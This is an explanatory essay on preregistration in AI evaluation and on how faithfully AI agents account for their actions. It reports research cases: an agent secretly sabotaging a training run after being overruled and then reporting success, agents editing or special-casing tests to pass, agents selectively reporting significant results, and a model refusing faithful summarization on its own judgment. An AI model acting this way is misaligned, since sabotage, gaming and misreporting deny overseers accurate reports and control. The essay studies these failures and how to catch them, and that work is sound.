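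Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, reports even larger effects from small changes in a test. A language model plays a text adventure with a limited number of moves, then declares how its quest turned out. The game software tracks the actual outcome. When the model could choose only between "complete" and "unreachable", it made one of these claims in 38 of 40 games. After Bronder added the option "incomplete", it made one of them in 7 of 40 games on the same maps. The two sets of games took place at different times, so other changes may have contributed.

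In another comparison, adding one sentence explaining how to win cut the number of games with a false claim from 18 of 59 to none of 58, partly because far fewer games with the added sentence reached a declaration. Bronder also found a recording error that would be easy to miss in a summary table. When one model wrote "But I do not halt yet", the system logged a declaration, with 75 percent confidence, that the quest was complete.

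The same test can give different results when it is repeated. On one map, ten identical runs produced five claims of "complete", four of "unreachable" and one game that ran out of budget. A researcher who disliked the result of a single run could run the test again, so a plan for an AI experiment has to fix the number of runs as well as the prompt and the scoring.

### Forecasting a model's misbehaviour before release

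OpenAI researchers have preregistered something much closer to a safety claim, a forecast of how often a new model would misbehave in public use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or encouraging self-harm, and the rates it found were the forecast. The team later compared the forecast with the rates in about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

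They registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. It covers nine of the 20 categories.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

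The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release, but did not change the hypotheses or statistical tests. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April.

They found two mistakes, both of which had made their own method look better. They had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7. They corrected both mistakes and published the results for all three versions. The table gives these results as p-values.

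| Version of the forecast | Better than assuming no change | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Amended 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version supported the first hypothesis. The second has a p-value just below 0.05 in the final version, but Williams and colleagues warn against calling this result confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the data. Without the history, a reader would have seen only a significant result. The third hypothesis survived because an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This assumes the audit would have caught any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

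The forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think engineers can fix.

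The article gives more prominence to a different result, which was not one of the registered tests. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Challenging Prompts. These figures combine GPT-5.4 with two earlier releases that the team analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method got the direction right in seven of the nine categories they shared. Of the four categories that changed most, the simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. That is encouraging, but four categories are too few to show which method predicts better.

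Even with these errors, a forecast like this is much easier to check than a promise that a model is safe, because it gives a rate for each misbehaviour and a period in which to measure it. But none of the three hypotheses included a rate at which OpenAI would hold the model back.

### A ledger of 177 predictions

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied how AI agents that rewrite their own instructions can lose their safeguards. Before each round of experiments, they froze their predictions and the code for scoring them. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held, and they could not score the other 6.

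A success rate of 64 percent is hard to interpret, because a team can raise it by adding easy predictions. The 14 tests behind the article's main claims are more informative, and only seven of them held. In three others, the result went in the predicted direction but did not fully meet the prediction. For example, the team expected the number of unprotected agents to rise steadily as a safeguard became more costly, but in groups of six the numbers were 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4. Two tests found a stronger effect than predicted, and in the other two a safety check worked less well than predicted.

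So and colleagues say that none of these misses reverses a main claim. This may be right about the direction of the effects, but a theory should also lose some credit for getting their size wrong, whether the prediction was too large or too small. The ledger lets readers judge this. It also shows that the team froze three sets of predictions after seeing related results, and came up with one of its main explanations after an early prediction had failed. Presenting that explanation as the original hypothesis would have been HARKing. Because the team disclosed the order of events, readers know to wait for new data before relying on the explanation.

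### What timestamps, hashes and run logs prove

So and colleagues protected their predictions with hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If researchers publish the hash of a secret prediction and later release the prediction, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. The hash carries no date, so somebody else, such as an independent registry, has to record when it appeared.

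Bronder relied mainly on run logs to show that the rules came before the results. Bronder kept the rules for one series of games in a code repository, which stores every saved version of a project. The final version was saved at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026, and the run began 18 seconds later. The run's log records that version's identifying code and that there were no unsaved changes. People can alter the dates in their own repositories, but this log links the results to that version of the rules. Bronder argues that faking the order would mean fabricating hours of games and millions of tokens of text.

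This is a good argument against forgery, but a researcher could cheat without forging anything by running the whole experiment privately, writing rules that suit the results, saving them and running it again. The second run would take hours and produce a genuine log. The 18-second gap isn't suspicious in itself, since it's sensible to start a run as soon as the rules are final. It does mean that Bronder had built and tried out the software before saving the rules, and the article confirms that a short test run had already passed.

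Bronder also discloses other weaknesses. The rules for an earlier series date from the middle of its run, though Bronder says nobody had read any results by then. One part of the later series started with unsaved changes, probably to an analysis script. Bronder plans to use a public registry and cryptographic timestamps for the next series, which will make the dates more secure but won't reveal an earlier private run.

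Failed predictions are some indirect evidence that a researcher registered them before seeing the results, because someone who had already seen the results would probably have registered a prediction that came true. For another series, Bronder registered a prediction that a heroic narrator would lead the model to make more definite claims than a narrator who wrote like a work log, but both narrators led to such claims in 19 of 60 games.

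OpenAI's forecast raises the same problem inside a company. The real conversations took place in March, weeks before the team amended its forecasts, and outsiders have only the team's word that nobody on it had looked at them. Williams and colleagues say they first registered on 6 March, before the release, but they planned to start measuring seven days after the release, and their sample starts on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. A time zone difference could explain this, and the conversations they sampled took place after the first registration in any case.

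| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in an independent registry | The plan existed by a certain date | Whether anyone had already run the test |
| Hash published in advance | The file has not changed since | Whether the researchers also hashed other predictions and kept them secret |
| Version code in a run log | Which rules and software produced these results | Whether there are other runs whose logs nobody released |
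| Signed statement that nobody has seen the outcomes | Who is responsible if it is false | Whether it is true |

Someone outside the team has to close these gaps. When researchers pay to use another company's model, an outsider could use that company's billing records to estimate roughly how many runs they made before registering. A developer that tests its own model holds all the records, so an outsider would need access to its internal logs.

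### Proposals for making preregistration routine

Vaccaro's template for AI experiments addresses private runs by requiring researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried during development and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Someone who tries fifteen prompts before choosing one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know, because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result. The template can't stop people from lying, but Vaccaro argues that it makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also have to share their raw outputs.

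The rest of the template covers choices that ordinary forms leave out. Researchers state their prompts word for word, the exact version of each model, and how they will treat refusals and garbled answers. If another model scores the answers, they specify that model and its prompt. They may adapt the study as they go if they write the rule beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 percent.

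Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment takes a dollar and thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. She replies that low costs make it easier to search for a desired result, which makes a plan more necessary. Horton and colleagues have a point, because a sceptic can rerun a cheap experiment with other prompts, which is rarely possible in medicine. But someone has to do that, and running the shared code unchanged reproduces only the version that the researcher chose to publish.

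Vaccaro's evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people, and she overstates it. She cites three comparisons as showing smaller effects and more null results (findings of no effect) in preregistered studies, but van den Akker and colleagues, who made one of those comparisons, found no significant difference in either.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for evaluating any kind of AI system. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a project plan, then register all three before they start. They can revise an earlier stage if they document the change. The protocol is meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams with no established procedure, but it is also partly a response to large developers. Carro and colleagues complain that these companies' recent model reports give very little information about why the companies chose their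 benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out.

Carro and colleagues base their case for registration on medicine and psychology, where they say it tends to reduce false positives. Comparisons in those fields have had more mixed results than this suggests. The researchers also apply their protocol to six examples, which can show that it is usable but not that it reduces selective reporting.

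Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call for mandatory preregistration in AI research, which they say conferences and journals don't yet require. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held workshops for preregistered work in 2020 and 2021, but such initiatives have attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams base their argument on failed replications in economics, cancer biology and psychology. These failures are a reason to worry about AI research, but they don't show that a mandate would help. Leading medical journals already required registration when Goldacre and colleagues found misreported outcomes in most of the trials they checked.

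Hofman and colleagues extended preregistration to predictive modelling, in which researchers train a model to forecast an outcome and judge it by its accuracy. A plan for such a study could specify which data the researchers will hold back for the final test and how they will measure accuracy. Gringras cites the work of Hofman and colleagues as proof that registration is feasible in computational research, and calls preregistration the most important protection against post hoc rationalization. There is little evidence for the latter claim, partly because, as Gringras says, preregistration hardly exists in AI safety evaluation.

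The four preregistered studies show that people who test AI systems can register predictions and report the ones that fail. This is evidence that registration makes changes and errors visible, but much weaker evidence that it changed what the researchers did, because there is no comparison group of similar studies without a registered plan.

AI researchers could test more easily than psychologists whether registering a plan restrains the people running a study. An organizer could give fifty teams the same question about the same models and randomly require half of them to register a plan. The organizer would then run every reasonable version of the experiment and see where each team's result falls in the full range. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions suggest that this is feasible. If registration restrains people, the teams with plans should report fewer results near either end of the range.

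## How accurately AI agents account for their own actions

Preregistration protects researchers from their own unreliable memories of why they did something. AI agents leave a fuller record than people do, because they often write out their reasoning before they act and summarize their work afterward. If these texts were accurate, users would have less need for a criterion fixed in advance.

An agent's account can mislead in three ways. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a web page load in under two seconds, and the agent cuts the load time from five seconds to three.

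- The account is false if the agent credits the improvement to compressing the images when it came from removing a video.
- The account is incomplete if the agent correctly describes removing the video but doesn't mention that it also deleted the customer reviews.
- The standard has shifted if the agent reports success because the page is now "much faster".

Every statement in the last report could be true, and the report could still mislead. A criterion written beforehand helps mainly with this kind of error, because the two-second target is on record and a three-second load time misses it. The target doesn't show what made the page faster, and it won't reveal the deleted reviews unless someone thought to include them in the criterion.

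*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) similarly distinguishes false explanations from incomplete ones. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before answering. The paper calls it faithful only if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and lists soundness and completeness as separate requirements.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models' explanations by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If removing the cue changes the model's answer, an accurate explanation should mention the cue, but the models' explanations almost never did.

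Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a similar test on two newer Qwen models. Some prompts were forum posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, with the user's opinion added as a cue. Others were exam questions with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". In each setting, the team took 150 cases in which the cue had changed the model's answer and asked the model why it gave that answer. The smaller model named the cue in 1 percent of the forum cases and 9 percent of the exam cases, and the larger model named it in 0 percent and 38 percent.

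Training the larger model on explanations checked by experiment raised these figures to 61 and 70 percent. But the trained model also cited the cue as a cause in about 30 percent of the cases where the cue had made no difference, so it had partly learned to cite cues regardless of their effect.

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might explain itself better in ordinary use. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for post hoc rationalization without planted cues by asking models pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave reasons for each answer, though at least one had to be wrong. One contradictory pair could be an ordinary mistake, so it takes many pairs to show that models are fitting their reasons to an answer.

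Karvonen and colleagues found more varied examples by searching a model's answers to real users' prompts. One prompt asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's fame in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the team moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about the rate expected if it picked two shows at random. The model's explanation was therefore false, or at least left out the main cause.

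Another prompt asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. The model planned the timeline's geopolitics in its reasoning, but in 27 cases it didn't mention how it would portray him. Replacing his name with a fictional one cut the peace-seeking portrayals to 3 of 30, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson probably overrode the request. What the model wrote in those 27 chains of thought may all have been true, but a reader could not have predicted the portrayal from them.

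These are hand-picked examples from a small model, so they show that such failures happen in ordinary use, but not how often. Checking whether the answer is right doesn't help much either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across the models and datasets it tested. Models did tend to be less certain of an answer when it depended on written steps other than those that should have supported it.

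### Changing one thing and running the model again

The *Phineas and Ferb* test is a counterfactual experiment. An investigator measures how often a behaviour occurs, changes one feature of the situation, runs the model again and compares the rates. The investigator doesn't have to trust the model's own explanation.

In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model had to explain code containing a function, "randomNum", with two inputs named "max" and "min". Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. The input names may have misled it, since "max" and "min" suggest the limits of the range. When the inputs were named "a" and "b" instead, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

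Further edits showed that most of the errors came from using the names "max" and "min" together. Neither name alone lowered accuracy much: the model was right about 93 percent of the time with "max" and "offset", and about 83 percent with "a" and "min". Adding comments that explained what the inputs actually did failed to prevent the error.

An AI investigator ran 5 to 15 experiments for each behaviour, editing suspected causes to see whether the behaviour changed, at a cost of one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues also gave another AI model three tools for reading the internal activity of the model under study. None of the tools improved that model's predictions of which edits would change the behaviour. Running the experiment is still more dependable, at least when the investigator can edit the suspected cause.

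AI investigators can also rationalize by fitting every case to one explanation, as Popper complained that Adler did. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the AI investigator's written explanations as facts, because many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. They score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits. When they showed Claude Opus 4.8 the forum cases and asked why the other model had answered as it did, Opus attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time, including in all the cases where the opinion had made no difference.

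An investigator can also keep changing the situation until the behaviour stops. Suppose an agent deletes a log that recorded its mistakes, and its developer hopes it was just confused. The developer rewrites the instructions ten times, and with the tenth version the agent leaves the log alone. This shows clearer instructions can prevent the deletion, but they might also have stopped an agent that wanted to hide its mistakes. With enough attempts, the developer could probably have found support for several other explanations. Writing down what each explanation predicts before each rerun would make it harder to fit the results to a preferred one.

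### Reports that leave out the important part

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated case in which an agent's summary was misleading mainly because of what it omitted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent at an AI company. The team planned to remove certain internal features from a model during training, and the project lead had overruled the agent's objection.

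In one run, the agent substituted a file of zeros for the data that specified which features to remove. The training ran for three hours and finished normally, but removed nothing. The agent considered mentioning the zeros, decided not to, and reported that the run had completed successfully without operational errors. When the project lead asked whether the summary left out any changes, the agent admitted what it had done.

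The agent secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs, though many interfered openly and told the team. These rates don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

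The training run finished without errors, so a criterion that required only this would not have caught the sabotage. A useful criterion would have had to check that the features were gone from the finished model. The project lead's direct question worked in this case, but it relied on the agent to answer honestly.

### Coding agents that look for a significant result

Data analysis is convenient for studying misleading reports because researchers can create data in which there is no effect to find. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and food insecurity, measured after 6 and 12 months.

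Four coding agents were asked to explore the data and provide one "compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would be expected to give a significant result in 5 percent of trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 percent.

If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once and reporting the best result would produce a false positive about 60 percent of the time. The agents with higher rates probably searched further, for instance by trying subgroups or different statistical models. Agents other than Luna typically reported running more than 300 tests when they found a significant result.

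Opus, Sonnet and Sol corrected nearly all their significant results for the number of tests somewhere in their work, and Luna corrected 58 percent. But no agent submitted a corrected p-value as its main finding. Depending on the agent, only 7 to 25 percent of the reports on significant results gave the corrected figure in their opening. A reader would often have found a warning in the full report, but usually not in the opening.

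Gunsilius and colleagues also developed a counterfactual test for an agent's choice of analysis. They rerun the agent on random subsets of the data. The analysis it originally chose looks at least as favourable as before in some subsets and less favourable in the rest. If the results had no influence on the choice, the agent should pick that analysis about equally often in both groups.

They applied this test to Luna's work on a survey about immigration and support for the welfare state. Luna had to find a compelling result for a think tank. It tried six outcomes and wrote in its log that this was only a "breadth check" and that the results were not driving its decisions. It then chose one of the six because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In the reruns, it picked the same analysis 79 times out of 500 when the data were favourable and 32 times out of 500 when they weren't. Luna's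 denial was misleading, although its log also contained the real reason. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result was weaker but still significant.

Reading a single analysis is unlikely to reveal this kind of selection. In another task, the team gave Luna the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs and asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. An AI reviewer judged 98.5 percent of Luna's analyses methodologically sound. Yet Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a particular measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result, so the problem Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths evidently affects agents too.

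An AI agent that accounts honestly for its actions in one task may not do so in the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its strongest result on the minimum-wage data, because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Reruns showed no sign that it had chosen its analysis based on the results. But the same model reported false positives in 74 percent of the simulated trials.

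### A standard that changes along the way

A model can also replace the user's task with one of its own. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled sources they were supposed to represent faithfully. In 65 percent of Claude's chains of thought on one group of sources, the model gave reasons not to do the task, such as that the source was misinformation, and then answered unfaithfully. GPT-4o, a much older model, more often departed from the source without mentioning it. Claude's reasoning looks responsible on its own, so a reader would need the original instruction to notice that Claude had judged the source's safety instead of reporting what it said.

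The clearest evidence of a shifting standard comes from coding agents that had to decide whether data supported a hypothesis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) found that subtle wording could nudge such agents towards searching for confirmation. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used a more explicit instruction and tested its effects on the agents' estimates and conclusions separately.

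Claude Code and Codex tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 independent runs for each combination of agent and prompt. One prompt was neutral, and the other was an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
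|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit rule for the conclusion | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, and the change could be due to chance, but its conclusions almost reversed. Someone who checked only its regressions would have found little wrong. The agent was doing what the user asked, so the prompt was partly at fault. Telling the agents that the researcher believed the hypothesis, without asking them to look for support, had no clear effect on their conclusions.

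Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that lacked a rule for what would count as support. With the neutral prompt, many of Claude Code's plans included one, for instance that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the other prompt, 12 plans had no such rule, and in at least 10 of those runs the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported. The agent openly loosened the standard less often. In one of three such runs, it introduced a new rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction, whether or not they were significant.

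But missing rules can't explain most of the change, because the number of plans without one rose only from 9 to 12. The published counts also imply that when the agent was told to seek support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. Some of those eight rules may have been easier to satisfy. The agent also quoted a rule from its plan in only two conclusions when told to seek support, compared with ten of 20 under the neutral prompt. The same agent wrote the plan, ran the analysis and drew the conclusion, and nothing required it to apply its own rule at the end.

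## Tests stated before an AI agent acts

A test fixed in advance restrains an agent only if someone else judges the result. A procedure that works this way has five steps:

1. Before acting, the agent writes down its plan, what it expects to observe if the plan works, which results would show that it has failed, and the response to each result.
2. A program saves this record with a timestamp in a place where the agent can't edit it.
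3. The agent does the work.
4. A separate checker, ideally an ordinary script, takes its own measurements and compares them with the record.
5. The checker carries out the response in the record, such as restoring the old version. If the measurements are missing or ambiguous, it stops and asks a person.

The checker has to measure the outcome itself. A checker that read only the agent's summary would have passed the training run that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged with a file of zeros. If the agent discovers halfway through that its plan was wrong, it can file a new version with a reason, but the old version stays on record and a person decides which one applies.

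### A database migration

The earlier example of a database migration had a single criterion, a row count. If the database belongs to an online shop, the agent could commit to three:

- After the copying, no rows are missing from the new database.
- The checker replays 1,000 of yesterday's queries on the new server, and the 95th-percentile delay is under 250 milliseconds. This means that about 950 of the queries get an answer within that time.
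- Once customers are using the new server, the checker counts failed requests. If more than 0.5 percent fail in the first 30 minutes, it switches back to the old server.

These criteria are clear and a script can apply them all, but each would let some serious damage through.

| Criterion | Damage that would pass | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Zero missing rows | Every row arrives, but the prices have lost their decimal points | Compare a hash of each row's contents |
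| 95th-percentile delay under 250 ms | Forty queries, all from the checkout page, take a minute each | Set a limit for the slowest query on each page |
| Rollback if errors pass 0.5 percent in 30 minutes | Refunds are 0.3 percent of requests, and every one fails | Count errors separately for each kind of request |

The third criterion also depends on traffic. If the agent makes the switch at 3 a.m. and only 100 requests arrive in half an hour, a single failure triggers a rollback. The plan should therefore set a minimum number of requests. The rollback can also lose orders from those 30 minutes, which exist only on the new server unless something copies them back.

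Agents do make the mistake in the first row of the table. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to recover 11 rows from a damaged database. It could read only five, so it guessed the others by continuing a pattern, then checked that its file had 11 rows. The hidden test compared the values, and the agent failed. In another task, an agent produced the correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The checker should therefore run after the agent has finished.

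### Tests written before the code

Programmers have long practised test-driven development, in which they write a test before the code that has to pass it. The practice also seems to help language models. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Mathews and Nagappan, in which models solved more programming problems when the prompt included test cases. But test cases also contain information about the task. If a test counts "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" as a palindrome, the model can infer that it should ignore punctuation. The improvement may come from this information, in which case examples that nobody uses as tests could help just as much.

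An agent that writes its own tests may write some that cannot fail. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests by coding agents with tests by people, partly by planting small bugs in the code and counting how many the tests caught. The agents' tests caught more bugs on average, though on large projects Codex's tests were only about as good as the human ones. But some of the agents' tests were vacuous, meaning they still passed after the function they were supposed to test was replaced by an empty stub. Vacuous tests were most common in Rust, a less widely used language, and among the three agents Claude Code wrote the largest share of them.

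The same method can expose, before an agent acts, a criterion that would pass whatever the agent did. In the migration, the checker could delete ten rows from a trial copy and confirm that the test for missing rows fails.

A checker that wrongly reports failures is harmful too. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), agents built web applications while a language model ran the tests and gave feedback. When Qwen3.5 did the testing, its mistaken verdicts led the developing agent to repair things that already worked, and used up the feedback budget before the agent reached the real faults. This is a reason to use a script for anything a script can measure.

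### Successive attempts to refute a hypothesis

Some claims have no single decisive test. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that uses AI agents to design and run several tests in a row. One hypothesis it tests is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule.

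A design agent works out something that should be true if the gene has no such role, for example that its activity is unrelated to that of other interleukin-2 genes. The agent sees the names and descriptions of the datasets but not the data, so it can't pick a test by looking at the results. A language model then checks that the test is relevant, and another agent runs the analysis and reports a p-value.

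The hypothesis is that the gene has an effect, and POPPER tries to refute the opposite claim, that it has none. The name is slightly misleading, because Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the theory they were proposing. As in an ordinary significance test, the hypothesis succeeds if "no effect" becomes hard to believe. Otherwise, it is unconfirmed, not refuted.

The system decides after each result whether to run another test. If it stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, each extra test would raise the chance of a false positive, as it does for a researcher who tries twenty analyses. The system therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if there is no effect.

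An e-value works like the payout of a bet against the claim of "no effect". You start with one dollar and stake all your money on each bet. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, so you shouldn't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Suppose three successive bets multiply your money by 2, 4 and 3, which leaves you with 24 dollars. You have passed 20 dollars, so you can reject "no effect" with at most a 5 percent risk of a false positive. In general, the threshold for rejecting the claim is 1 divided by the error rate you are willing to accept.

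After two bets you had only 8 dollars, and you could place a third without penalty, which is the advantage over p-values. But each bet has to be fair given everything that happened before it, so the agent must choose each test before seeing that test's data. It must also count every test. If the four results were 2, 4, 0.5 and 3, the product would be 12, but leaving out the 0.5 would bring it back to 24.

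In the ZAP70 example, POPPER's e-value is 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value.

| Test | P-value | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 system? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity vary with that of related genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity affect the system? | No result | | |
| Do rare variants go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

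The three e-values in the table multiply to about 61, twice the published total. The system apparently gave the test with no result an e-value of 0.5, a cautious way to treat a failed run. Huang and colleagues accepted an error rate of 10 percent, so the threshold was 10 and the hypothesis passed.

To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the data so that any real relationship disappeared. They also measured power, the share of true hypotheses that the system confirmed.

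| Set of hypotheses | False positives | False positives without the relevance check | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench, from six fields | 10.3% | 13.4% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 59.1% |

The error rates are close to the 10 percent that the theory allows, but POPPER missed around four in ten true hypotheses. Without the relevance check, false positives more than tripled in the two genetic sets. An irrelevant test can give a significant result for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, and e-values can't correct for that. The quality of the model also matters. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78 percent. Misread p-values were the most common cause of POPPER's failures, followed by badly designed tests.

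Huang and colleagues didn't test a version in which the design agent could see the data before choosing tests. Their results therefore show that the whole system works fairly well, but not how much hiding the data contributes to this.

### Predicting the effect of each change

Lin and colleagues applied a similar idea, which they call a "falsifiable contract", to coding agents. In their system, one agent tries to improve another's harness (its instructions, tools, memory and other surrounding software). With every edit, the first agent records the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The system then reruns all 89 tasks, compares the results with these predictions, and reverts edits that didn't work. The first agent is not allowed to change the scoring program or the model's settings.

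The coding agent's success rate rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent over ten rounds. The 77.0 percent figure is from the best round and was measured on the same tasks that guided the edits to the agent's harness, so it probably overstates the improvement. On 500 tasks from another benchmark, the agent solved 75.6 percent with the edited harness and 75.2 percent with the original.

About 34 percent of the fixes the agent predicted happened, and it had predicted 51 percent of the fixes that happened. Both figures are roughly five times what random guessing would give. The agent was much worse at predicting damage. Only 12 percent of the tasks it listed as at risk broke, and it had listed only 11 percent of the tasks that broke. An agent's own list of warning signs may therefore leave out most of the harm its actions will cause. The system still detected the harm because it reran every task, including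 those the agent thought were safe.

Nobody knows whether writing down the predictions helped. Lin and colleagues tested parts of the improved harness separately, but they didn't run the system without predictions. Simply reverting every edit that lowered the score might have worked as well.

One of their cases shows the risk of letting an agent waive a rule. An earlier edit had added a guard that stopped the coding agent from deleting finished work unless it typed an override code. When asked to set up a website, the agent got the site working, then used the code to delete the page and leave things "clean" for grading. It failed the task. A later edit removed the override for such deletions.

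The agent in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to preregistration. It states its beliefs about its surroundings as rules of the form "under condition C, action A will have result Y". Before testing a rule, it fixes which results would count for or against it. If the condition didn't occur or the result was unclear, the test counts as inconclusive. The event that first suggested a rule is never enough to establish it, which protects against a form of HARKing.

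In simulated household tasks, this agent succeeded 66 percent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76 percent with GPT-5.4. A version that couldn't use any learned rules succeeded 43 and 45 percent of the time, respectively. The improvement is large, but the comparison tests whether using learned rules helps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of setting the criteria in advance.

### Agents that aim at the test

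An agent that knows the criterion may satisfy it without doing the job. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by having a language model alter the tests for tasks from two existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. In some tasks, the model changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In others, it kept the correct test and added a second with a different expected answer. Agents' instructions were to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated.

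Among tasks with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of those in large software projects but only 2.9 percent of the small, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests even though they were told not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the result it required. When two tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

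Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing the cheating.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Agents could no longer edit them, but other tricks still worked |
| Let the agent stop and call a person | Cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
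| Use stricter instructions | On small problems with contradictory tests, cheating fell from 92 to 1 percent for GPT-5, but o3 still cheated in 33 percent |

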